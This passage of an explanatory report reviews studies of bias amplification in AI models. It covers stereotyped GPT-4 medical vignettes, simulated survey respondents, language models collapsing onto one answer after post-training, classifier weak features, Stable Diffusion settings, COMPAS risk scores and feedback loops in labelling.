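Medical teachers train students with short fictional cases called vignettes, which a language model can write in any quantity. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, examined vignettes that GPT-4 wrote for a range of conditions and found consistent stereotypes about which kinds of patient have which disease. Later audits used the study's prompts as a template.

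In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) adapted ten of those prompts for 15 cardiovascular conditions. They sent each prompt 100 times per condition to both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o, which gave 1,000 cases per condition from each model. As the reference, they used the share of men and women with each condition in large US health datasets.

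GPT-4 showed too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o did so in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and showed too many women in the other four, by 17 points. Three examples show why the direction of the real majority matters:

| Condition | Model | Men in US data | Men in generated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | About 50% | 90% |
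| Hypertension | GPT-4 | About 49% | 88% |
| Myocardial infarction (heart attack) | GPT-4o | About 61% | 93% |

Heart attack is a clear case of overall amplification, because most real patients are men and GPT-4o inflated their share by 32 points. Heart failure and hypertension are split almost evenly between men and women, so there is almost no majority to inflate. GPT-4 erred towards men in nearly every condition, whatever the real split, so its pattern looks more like a uniform shift towards men than an exaggeration of real differences.

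Krieger and colleagues deliberately included conditions with known or perceived sex differences, so 14 out of 15 is not an estimate for medicine as a whole. Both models are old by late 2026, but comparing them shows that a newer version can have a lower average error and still produce very lopsided results for a particular disease.

In another test from the same study, the researchers took 50 real patients' hospital notes, changed only the gender, and asked GPT-4o 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. The model ranked the correct diagnosis significantly lower for women in eight notes and for men in three. Some of these differences were tiny. The average rank for coronary artery disease was 3.06 for women and 3.03 for men, while for abdominal aortic aneurysm it was 9.11 for women and 6.23 for men. Changing a single detail isolates its effect without a reference distribution,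 but does not show how large the effect should be. Some heart conditions are more common in one sex, so a doctor who accounts for base rates may also rank them differently for men and women.

### Asking persona by persona or asking for percentages

Pollsters and companies have started to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. In one method, which researchers call silicon sampling, they describe a person to the model, ask for that person's answer, and repeat this for many people. The alternative is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each option. This produces a described distribution, which the model states in a single reply.

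In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared simulated individual answers with direct estimates of group percentages. They took 84 questions on political issues from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by gender, race (white or non-white) and ideology (five categories), which gave 1,680 pairs of a question and a group. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as a member of the group. In separate requests, it stated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

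They compared the results with the real answers using the earth-mover's distance, which measures how far along the scale answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, it counts a mistake between "agree" and "strongly agree" as smaller than one between "agree" and "disagree". The described distributions were closer to the real ones in 77% of the pairs and had the more accurate average answer in 73%.

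The largest difference was in the spread. On average, the standard deviation was 0.423 too small for the persona answers and 0.042 too large for the described distributions. For scale, a yes-or-no question with answers coded 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of 0.42 when people split 77 to 23, and zero when they all agree. In many of the pairs, the model gave the same answer all 20 times.

Part of the described distributions' advantage in earth-mover's distance comes from the simulation using only 20 answers. With that few, even a perfect simulator would miss a 70% share by about 8 percentage points on average, just by chance. This is close to the described distributions' average error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But chance cannot explain the lack of spread, because 20 random answers from a divided public would almost never be identical.

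When a group is nearly unanimous, repeating one answer is a good approximation. If 97% of very liberal respondents support a policy, 20 identical answers in support are off by 3 points, while a described distribution of 85 to 15 is off by 12. Gong and colleagues found that persona answers did better in some such cases. Described distributions can therefore be too spread out, and some methods for correcting skew make this worse.

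A model's description of how a group's answers are distributed may also draw on published results instead of general knowledge of the group. The survey data came out in March 2023, before GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff of October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training data included results broken down by these groups, but they cannot rule it out.

Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage with four other models and two other surveys. They used 10 questions on social attitudes from the US General Social Survey and 16 questions on values from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They gave the model the profile of a real respondent and asked either for that person's answer or for the probability of each possible answer. They then pooled the results over about 100 respondents per question.

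Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Values between 0 and 1 are not comparable across the two measures. For example, a 70–30 split and a 50–50 split have a total variation distance of 0.20 but a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.03.

| Model | US attitudes, single answers | US attitudes, probabilities | World values, single answers | World values, probabilities |
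|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Asking for probabilities helped every model on both surveys. But the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed to produce readable probabilities in 57% of the US cases and 85% of the international ones, and Haiku failed in 40% of the international ones. The table includes only readable answers, so those entries describe only the cases that worked.

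Chen and colleagues also checked how often the models guessed the individual respondent's answer. Their benchmark was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and no model exceeded 28%. These results are evidence against using simulated respondents to predict individuals. They are only weak evidence about whether a simulated population has the right spread, because the lookup table itself gives everyone in a group the same answer.

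A model can give consistent percentages that are still wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to distribute a traveller's preferences over 300 US airports. When they repeated the request to one model, its top destinations soon stopped changing, but answers differed widely between models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50, while changing the traveller's details or the circumstances of the trip shifted a model's answers by only 0.13 to 0.33. These distributions cannot all match the preferences of real travellers, so an evaluator who gets the same percentages twenty times still has to compare them with human data.

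### When the average is right and the distribution is wrong

Suppose half the shoppers in a survey buy one pack of noodles and half buy nine. A model that always answers "five" gets the average right, but no shopper buys five packs. The earth mover's distance between the model's answers and the real ones is 4, because every answer would have to change by four packs.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in *Beyond Averages*. They used data from a 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans imagined a weekly grocery trip under 12 promotions, such as coupons and free gifts. For each promotion, the participants said whether they would buy instant noodles, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packs. Ten models answered the same questions in the role of each participant. The data had never been public, so the models could hardly have learned the results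 in training.

For the number of packs, the researchers compared the models with two simple predictors made from the human data. One always gives the human average for the promotion in question. The other ignores the promotion and uses the distribution of all the human answers pooled together. The table includes three of the ten models:

| Predictor | Error in the average, in packs | Earth-mover's distance, in packs |
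|---|---|---|
| Human average for each promotion | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |

A predictor with a perfect average has a distribution four times as far from the human one as the pooled answers do. Among the models, Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to the human averages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the distributions. The earth-mover's distance is always at least as large as the error in the average, and the gap between them measures how much error cancels out in the average. For Qwen the gap is about one pack, because its overestimates and underestimates largely offset each other. For Gemini it is close to zero, because nearly all of its error is in one direction.

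None of the ten models predicted people's answers as well as the pooled human answers did. This benchmark is hard to beat, because the promotions made little difference to what people bought and the pooled answers include the ones they are meant to predict. With only 52 participants, a second group of people would also have differed somewhat from the first. But it would probably have come much closer than the best model, which was more than twice as far off as the pooled answers.

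When asked whether to buy at all, four models produced only yes answers. Their average error was 4.8 percentage points, so about 95% of the human answers were also yes. The average error can therefore be small even when a model never produces the minority answer.

The models did best at choosing brands. The best model's Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pooled human answers. But the prompts already contained much of the distribution, because they told the model how strongly each participant preferred each brand, for instance 50% for one, 30% for another and 20% for the third.

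Moon and colleagues also found that asking a model to reason before it answered made the match worse. The average divergence rose from 0.264 without reasoning to 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with reasoning in a set structure. They suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to one typical answer. Gong and colleagues asked for a justification first in all of their persona prompts but only some of their prompts for percentages, so reasoning may have narrowed the persona answers a little. However, an effect of the size Moon and colleagues found would not explain the whole gap.

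### Groups that differ too much

Simulated respondents can also show association amplification, even when their totals are right. Chen and colleagues measured this by calculating how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains, both for real respondents and for the models. The scale runs from 0%, where the groups answer alike on average, to 100%, where everyone in a group gives the same answer and only the groups differ.

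Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the share explained by political views rose from about 10% in Americans' answers to between 60% and 69% in the models'. Most other combinations of question and characteristic showed smaller increases.

Asking for probabilities brought the totals much closer to the real ones but did not solve this problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the US questions, the median increase in explained variation was 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 with probabilities. An evaluator who looked only at the totals would have thought the simulation was nearly perfect.

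The exaggeration can mislead someone who uses the simulation to decide which group to approach. With single answers from Sonnet, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups was typically 2.3 times its real size on the US questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. The simulation ranked the wrong group highest in half of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On one question about government responsibility, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points in reality and 74 in the simulation.

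Small samples make such gaps look larger than they are. Chen and colleagues compared about 100 simulated respondents per question with human figures from the full surveys. Dividing 100 people into seven political categories leaves about 14 in each, and even if all the groups came from the same population, chance differences between them would make the categories explain about 6% of the variation. This could account for some of the wrong groups and the smaller increases, but it is far too small to explain the 67% figure.

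*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) avoided this difficulty by also comparing human samples of equal size with one another. Party identification explained at most 1.2 times as much variation in one human sample as in another, but 2.5 to 7.6 times as much in the simulated samples as in the human ones. The study used questions from three US surveys and three recent models, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol.

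The simulated partisans also resembled one another more than real ones do. Within each party, the standard deviation of their answers was 41% to 91% of that among real people. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people. A simulated respondent's party therefore predicted their other opinions far better than a real person's party does.

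GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme results on all these measures. However, it answered all the questions for a persona in one reply, where it could fit each answer to the previous ones, while the other two models answered each question separately. The researchers also tested it on only one of the three surveys. The comparison therefore shows that a recent and capable model still exaggerated, but not that more capable models exaggerate more.

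Adding randomness can make these figures look better without making the simulated people more realistic. Bang and colleagues tried a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more frequent, as well as instructions to avoid stereotypes and invented life stories. With Qwen, these changes weakened the excessive correlations, but mainly because each persona answered less predictably.

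To detect this, Bang and colleagues compared repeated answers from the same persona with those of real respondents who took a survey twice, ten days apart. The personas' consistency fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When the researchers then made the personas' answers as consistent as people's, the improvement in the correlations disappeared. An evaluator should therefore put each question to each persona more than once, and check whether the variety in the answers comes from differences between personas or from inconsistent answers by the same persona.

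## Finding the cause of the skew

A gap between a model's outputs and the reference can come from a poor comparison, a decision rule, the training data, the training method or the settings that generate the outputs, and each needs a different repair. The easiest tests come first because they don't change the model. An evaluator should check that the reference matches the prompts, since a mismatch accounted for about two thirds of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion. The evaluator should then separate the effect of hard predictions from the effect of miscalibrated probabilities. Any remaining gap comes from training or, for a generator, from its settings.

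### Classifiers: too much weight on faint cues

If a classifier still predicts one class too often, the next test is to retrain it on more data, or on less if no more is available. Leino and colleagues calculated the gap for the best possible classifier, and it does not depend on the size of the training set. A gap that shrinks as the training set grows must therefore have another source. One source they found is "weak" features.

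A feature is any measurement that a classifier uses. It is weak if its average differs little between the two classes compared with its spread. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses a class according to whether the total is above zero. Weak features should have small weights, but training on few examples tends to make those weights too large. If most of the weak features point to the same class, the errors in their weights together push the total toward that class.

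Suppose half of all loan applicants repay, and 100 weak cues all point towards repayment. Each cue averages 0 among defaulters and 1 among repayers, so it averages 0.5 overall. With the correct weight of 0.01, the cues add 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the average score, and a constant of −0.5 cancels this out. With a weight of 0.03, they add 1.5. If the constant stays at −0.5 instead of falling to −1.5, the average score is 1 too high, and the model predicts repayment too often even though the base rate is 50%. Moving the threshold would close this gap, but it can close an overall gap whatever the cause, so its success doesn't help identify the cause.

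Leino and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with a 50/50 base rate, where the best classifier has no gap. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and all the weak features pointed to the same class. They trained classifiers on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. The gap grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training examples. It appeared only when the weak features were noisy enough, and with more training examples, they had to be noisier.

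The training algorithm mattered too. Logistic regression and support vector machines, another type of linear classifier, had nearly the same gap when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. With other algorithms, logistic regression had a smaller gap, and in fewer settings, while a support vector machine had little gap. Retraining the same type of model with a different algorithm is therefore another test that takes little compute.

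A more direct test is to remove the weak features. Leino and colleagues ranked features by their influence on the output, kept those that pushed hardest towards each class, and set the weights of the rest to zero. They chose the cut-offs that gave the smallest gap without increasing the error on the training data. For deep networks, they did this in the last layer, which is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers compute.

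| Data | Majority's true share | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, "attractive" label (deep network) | 50.4% | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Prostate | 51.0% | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 51.9% | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Glioma | 69.4% | 17.4 | 12.2 | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Colon | 64.5% | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
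| Artificial data, 1,000 weak features | 50.0% | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

(The paper's running text gives the original prostate accuracy as 57.7%.)

The rise in accuracy on the prostate data is better evidence than the smaller gap, which is unsurprising because the search looked for the smallest gap. The original classifier put about 98% of cases in one class, although its features were enough to classify 90% of cases correctly.

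These results support the claim about excess weight better than the claim about unequal numbers of features. In the prostate data, only 44.4% of the features pointed to the majority class, so that class didn't have more features than the other. A second method, which removed features from the class with more until the numbers were equal, left gaps of 47.2 points in the prostate data and 7.7 in CelebA.

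Removing features also did almost nothing for the artificial data, which had been built to show the effect. The 1,000 weak features in that data would together separate the classes almost perfectly (D, the distance between the classes, is about 18), while the two strong features alone would allow only 76% accuracy. Because the procedure was not allowed to increase the training error, it probably could not drop many of the weak features. This cause therefore remains possible even when removing features does not help.

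### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

For association amplification, the main question is whether the model can recognise the group more easily than the class. Hall and colleagues built an image task in which they could control both. They randomly divided the categories of a picture collection into "positive" and "negative" classes, then inverted some of the images to represent group membership. In one version they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion was unrelated to what the pictures showed but easy to detect. A network trained to detect it was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs.

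Amplification, measured with the group-to-label score, was strongest early in training, then declined before rising slightly near the end. The networks soon did well on images from the usual group for their class, while accuracy on the other images started very low and rose slowly. Hall and colleagues suggest that the networks first used inversion because it was the quickest way to reduce errors, and later learned to recognise the objects.

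Two experiments tested this explanation. The first swapped the roles, so that inversion became the class and the objects determined the group. The networks then reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. The second experiment blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group photograph was faint, the networks reduced the bias. Amplification began to rise once the group photograph was more visible than the class photograph, and it became positive as the group photograph grew clearer still. Because these experiments changed the supposed cause directly, they are stronger evidence than a correlation across trained models.

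A developer can look for the same pattern by saving copies of a model during training and calculating accuracy for each combination of class and group. If the group cue is easy to learn, early accuracy would be high on typical combinations and low on the others. If this gap is still narrowing at the end, training may have stopped too soon. A developer could also test directly whether the group is easier to learn than the class by training a separate model to recognise each, but many will not want to build a predictor of a sensitive attribute.

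Model size is the next thing to vary, since amplification fell and then rose as the networks gained layers or as their layers got wider. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the same effect. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small network can use only the easy group cue, while a very large one can learn both cues and uses the group cue to become more confident. They did not test this explanation separately. Amplification was lowest at a weight decay of 0.00052, but accuracy was highest at 0.00019, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone may miss the setting with the least amplification.

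Training set size has a less regular effect here than in the experiments on weak features. Amplification was also low with very little data, perhaps because the networks had not yet learned the bias. Developers therefore need to compare several sizes, since comparing only two could lead them to the wrong conclusion. The study covers only two classes and two artificial groups, and real groups may be much harder to recognise than an inverted photograph.

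### Training one model for several groups

Another possible cause is training a single model on all groups together. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare it with a separate model for each group. They define amplification by errors, not by how often a model gives each answer:

amplification = (gap in error between groups, one shared model) / (gap in error between groups, separate models)

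Suppose separate models have errors of 0.10 for one group and 0.14 for another, while a shared model has errors of 0.10 and 0.18. The gap doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, giving an amplification of 2. A value below 1 means sharing narrows the gap. A shared model could leave every prediction rate correct and still score above 1, so these figures are not comparable with B or the directional measure.

The theory concerns ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. To represent model size, Subramonian and colleagues first combine the d original features at random into m new ones, then fit a weight to each. This model is a much simplified neural network. The results depend largely on the ratios d/n and m/n, where n is the number of training examples.

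One prediction is that sharing a model between groups can amplify the gap between them even when the groups are equally large and no feature is misleadingly linked to either. If there are more features than examples, amplification peaks when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, and it stays above 1 for larger models. In large models, it is especially strong when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Adding parameters or features can therefore widen the gap.

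The theory also predicts how amplification changes with the penalty and with training time. In this model, a heavier penalty has a similar effect to shorter training. With a heavy penalty or very short training, the ratio is close to 1. As training continues, the ratio tends to rise above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and to fall below 1 in smaller models. When the numbers of parameters and examples are nearly equal, the ratio first falls and then rises, so there may be a best time to stop training.

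This seems to conflict with the image experiments, where amplification was greatest early in training. But Hall and colleagues measured prediction rates and gave the networks an easy group cue, while the theory concerns differences in error and applies even without such a cue. Developers should therefore track the measure that matters for their application throughout training, rather than assume that longer training always helps or always harms.

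The formulas closely matched simulations on artificial data. Subramonian and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, using handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. In training, they gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones a wrong label. When each colour had its own model, the gap in error was large because the green model had poor labels to learn from. A shared model also learned from the red digits, and its gap was much smaller. The theory predicts this reduction, but the experiment did not test its predictions about when large models amplify bias. Those predictions still depend on the assumptions that the data is roughly normally distributed and that the network lacks the nonlinear steps real ones use.

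A developer can test for this cause without the theory by training a separate model for each group and comparing the gaps with the shared model's. The comparison would be cleaner if the shared and separate models were trained on equal amounts of data, since a separate model normally has fewer examples.

### Image generators: change the settings first

An evaluator can change an image generator's settings before retraining anything. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Roos and colleagues varied the guidance scale, the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added along the way.

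Guidance works by comparing two predictions at each step, one that takes account of the request and one that ignores it:

guided prediction = prediction with request + w × (prediction with request − prediction without request)

Here w is the guidance scale. At w = 0, the generator uses its prediction for the request unchanged. A larger w exaggerates the features that distinguish the requested kind of image from images in general. If most lawyers in the training images are men, these features can include looking male, so a larger w can increase the skew.

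More steps usually increased the skew too. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of Stable Diffusion images that fitted the gender stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased, so the other gender fell from about 1 image in 20 to 1 in 77. Each figure comes from hundreds or thousands of images, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Image quality stopped improving after fairly few steps, but the skew kept growing.

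Adding fresh noise increased the skew, but only during a middle stretch of the process. Roos and colleagues had expected such random departures from the usual path to reduce it by producing rare images more often. They suggest that the generator determines the biased attribute during that middle stretch, and that a random jump is more likely to land on a path to the common answer. The errors from using few steps, in contrast, seemed to make rare images more common.

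If the skew changes with the settings while the model stays the same, the settings are at least part of the cause. To estimate what the model itself has learned, an evaluator can turn off guidance and fresh noise and use many steps, which brings the output closest to an exact solution of the model's equations. If those images are still more skewed than a matched training reference, the evaluator can look for the cause of the remaining skew in training. Some settings may interact, but Roos and colleagues mostly varied one at a time.

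### Language models: one answer in place of a spread

A language model can give the same answer almost every time even when the prompt includes the proportions it should follow. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always chose B. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of replies.

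Here too, the first thing to check is whether the sampling settings caused the skew, and the model's probabilities can show this. For the 70/30 request, the log probabilities of the two answers differed by 14.75, which makes A about e^14.75, or 2.5 million, times as likely as B. Sampling temperature divides this difference. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(70/30) = 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. The interface allows a maximum of 2, at which A would still be about 1,600 times as likely as B. The collapse was therefore already present in the model's probabilities.

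Giving the model a procedure did not help. In one test, it had to name a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if the number was below 0.7. All its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

The next test is to ask the model to describe the distribution. If the percentages it states are close to the reference but its repeated answers are not, a lack of knowledge cannot be the main cause. A correct description means little in the 70/30 task, because the model could copy the percentages from the request. Survey questions are more informative. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different people. The total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the percentages for the whole population. Asking for percentages therefore removed more than half of the error,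 but the remaining error is still large, and more varied answers would not necessarily correct it.

Matching the personas to the actual respondents did not reduce the 0.46, so a poor choice of personas was not the cause. In a smaller test, the model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the distance from the survey, because a real person might also answer consistently.

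### Comparing the model before and after post-training

To find out whether post-training caused the collapse, an evaluator can run the same test on the base model, the version from before post-training. Jang and colleagues did this for three open models, using five target distributions such as a fair coin and a 70/30 split. The table gives the average total variation distance from the targets:

| Model | Post-training | Base model | Assistant |
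|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Includes human preferences | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Example answers, without preference training | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Several stages, including preferences | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models did not sample well either, but every assistant was worse on average. There were exceptions on individual tasks. For example, the Llama assistant came within 0.02 of the 70/30 split, closer than its base model, so "cannot sample" in the paper's title is too strong.

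The base models saw three worked examples before each request and the assistants saw none, which might explain part of the gap between them. To check, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from the assistant's, then added different amounts of that difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The assistant's distance was 0.540 with its usual chat format, so the format may account for some of the gap but not most of it.

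Further training does not always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on a huge additional amount of text, but not as an assistant, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released each intermediate version, the distance rose at every stage of post-training:

| OLMo-2 version | Distance from the targets | Rise |
|---|---|---|
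| Base model | 0.236 | |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After training with rewards for checkable answers | 0.442 | 0.031 |

The stages build on one another, so the table shows when the distance rose but not what each stage would do alone. The comparisons with base models also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger assistants from five other families, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each favoured one number too, but there were no matching base models to compare them with.

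### Do human raters cause the collapse?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse to the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text and find it more believable. If raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers, training on their choices will make typical answers more common. The paper calls this preference "typicality bias".

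To look for it, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts from a public dataset, with equal ratings for correctness within each pair. They then checked whether raters found the answer that a base model considered more probable to be more helpful. They wrote the reward for an answer y, leaving out random noise, as

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real quality, p₀(y) is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

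Preference training typically maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model gives two such answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and α is 0.57. With β = 1, the exponent is 1.57 and the more common answer rises to 79%. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and it rises to 99.7%. If the penalty is weak, a small preference for typical text can make the model collapse almost completely onto the more common answer.

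The estimate of α does not show how much of the collapse in real assistants comes from raters. *Verbalized Sampling* fits α to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate can't be used directly as the exponent for a story or a joke. The formula also only sharpens the base model's distribution, so if an assistant's most likely answer was not the base model's most likely among equally good ones, something else must have contributed.

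The Mistral assistant had no preference training, yet its distance from the targets rose by more than the Llama assistant's. This is the clearest evidence that the collapse does not require preference training. In OLMo-2, about 41% of the total rise came from training on example answers, and another 44% then came during preference training. Typicality bias could explain much of that 44%, and the example answers might also favour typical text if people or other assistants selected them. On present evidence, typicality bias is a plausible contributor to the collapse but not its sole cause.

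Other studies disagree about which stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites one in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites another in which the worst stage differed between model families. It also shows mathematically that training on example answers has no built-in tendency to narrow the outputs, so the result depends on the model and the examples. An evaluator should therefore test the model in question before and after each training stage. If the answers had already collapsed before preference training, raters' choices cannot be the main cause.

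When the training data are public, the last step is to search them for the favoured answer. For example, several language models often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias when asked for a story. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traced this habit to the training documents of one open model. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, the source was 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

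## Tracing the effects on people and on later training data

When a model gives the common answer too often, most of its mistakes are about people for whom the rare answer is true. Whether those mistakes hurt them depends on what happens to someone who gets the common answer.

The loan model predicted that 83 of 100 applicants would repay, but only 70 did. Suppose a second model classifies 100 insurance claims that already look suspicious. It labels 83 as fraudulent, but only 70 are.

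| True outcome | Cases | Wrong predictions | Effect for loans | Effect for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (repays, or fraudulent) | 70 | 4 (6%) | 4 reliable borrowers get no loan | 4 fraudsters get paid |
| Rare (defaults, or honest) | 30 | 17 (57%) | 17 people get loans they will not repay | 17 honest customers get nothing |

B is 0.13 for both models, but the loan model wrongly denies money to 4 people and the claims model to 17. The lender pays for most of the loan model's other mistakes, although a loan that someone cannot repay may harm the borrower too. Overpredicting the common answer can also do harm when that answer withholds a benefit. For example, most exam answers do not earn a top score, so a scorer that overstates this majority denies top marks to good answers, including those of English learners.

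A model can harm one group more than another even if it treats people with the same true outcome alike. Suppose group A made 50 of the claims, 5 of them honest, and group B made the other 50, 25 of them honest. If the model rejects 57% of the honest claims in each group, it wrongly rejects about 3 people in group A and 14 in group B. An evaluator should count the people harmed in each group as well as compare error rates.

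### Risk scores in criminal justice

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tried to separate the racial disparity in the COMPAS data from the disparity that a model adds. Using 60,789 records collected by the news organisation ProPublica, they trained a logistic regression to predict who had a high score. They compared the disparate impact ratio in the data with the ratio in the predictions. This ratio divides one group's rate by another's, so 1 means equal rates.

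| Comparison | Ratio in the data | Ratio in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants and all others | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Hispanic defendants and all others | 0.59 | 0.52 |

According to the study, the first row means that Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to count as high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. This reading puts the other group's high-risk rate in the numerator, although the paper's written definition puts it in the denominator. The increase was too large to be due to chance.

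The study attributes 20.58% of the final bias to the model and the rest to the data, but this is a miscalculation. The distance from a ratio of 1 grew by 20.58%, from 0.518 to 0.625, and that increase makes up 17% of the final distance.

A more serious limitation is that the labels were COMPAS's own scores, so 0.48 is the disparity in the deployed tool's output and 0.38 is the disparity in an imitation of it. The comparison shows that a model trained on another system's scores can widen the relative disparity in them. To find out whether COMPAS itself amplifies disparities, an evaluator would have to compare its scores with the data its developer used, and the company keeps the model secret. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they tested common models rather than COMPAS, but say COMPAS probably increases bias at least as much because it performs worse than those models. However, a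 less accurate model does not necessarily amplify more.

The ratio can also fall when the gap in percentage points stays the same. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of the other have high scores, a ratio of 0.5. If a model predicts high scores for 32% and 12%, the ratio drops to 0.375, but the gap is still 20 points. This could easily happen here, because high scores were in the minority and hard predictions tend to make a minority answer rarer. An evaluator therefore needs the four rates as well as the two ratios.

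The evidence about the deployed tool's errors is better. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Critics replied that such a difference can arise when groups reoffend at different rates. Records of rearrest are also an imperfect measure of who commits crimes. The finding shows how the tool's errors were distributed, but not that the tool enlarged a disparity in its training data.

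### When predictions become labels

Training one model on another's scores is one step of a feedback loop. In a simple example of such a loop, the models train on photographs of health workers. 70% of the workers are nurses and 30% are doctors, but nothing in the photographs shows which is which. Each new training set has 100 photographs. People label half of them correctly, and the current model labels the rest.

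| How the model labels | Nurses among people's 50 labels | Nurses among the model's 50 labels | Nurses in the new training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard predictions | 35 | 50 | 85% |
| Sampling, on average | 35 | 35 | 70% |

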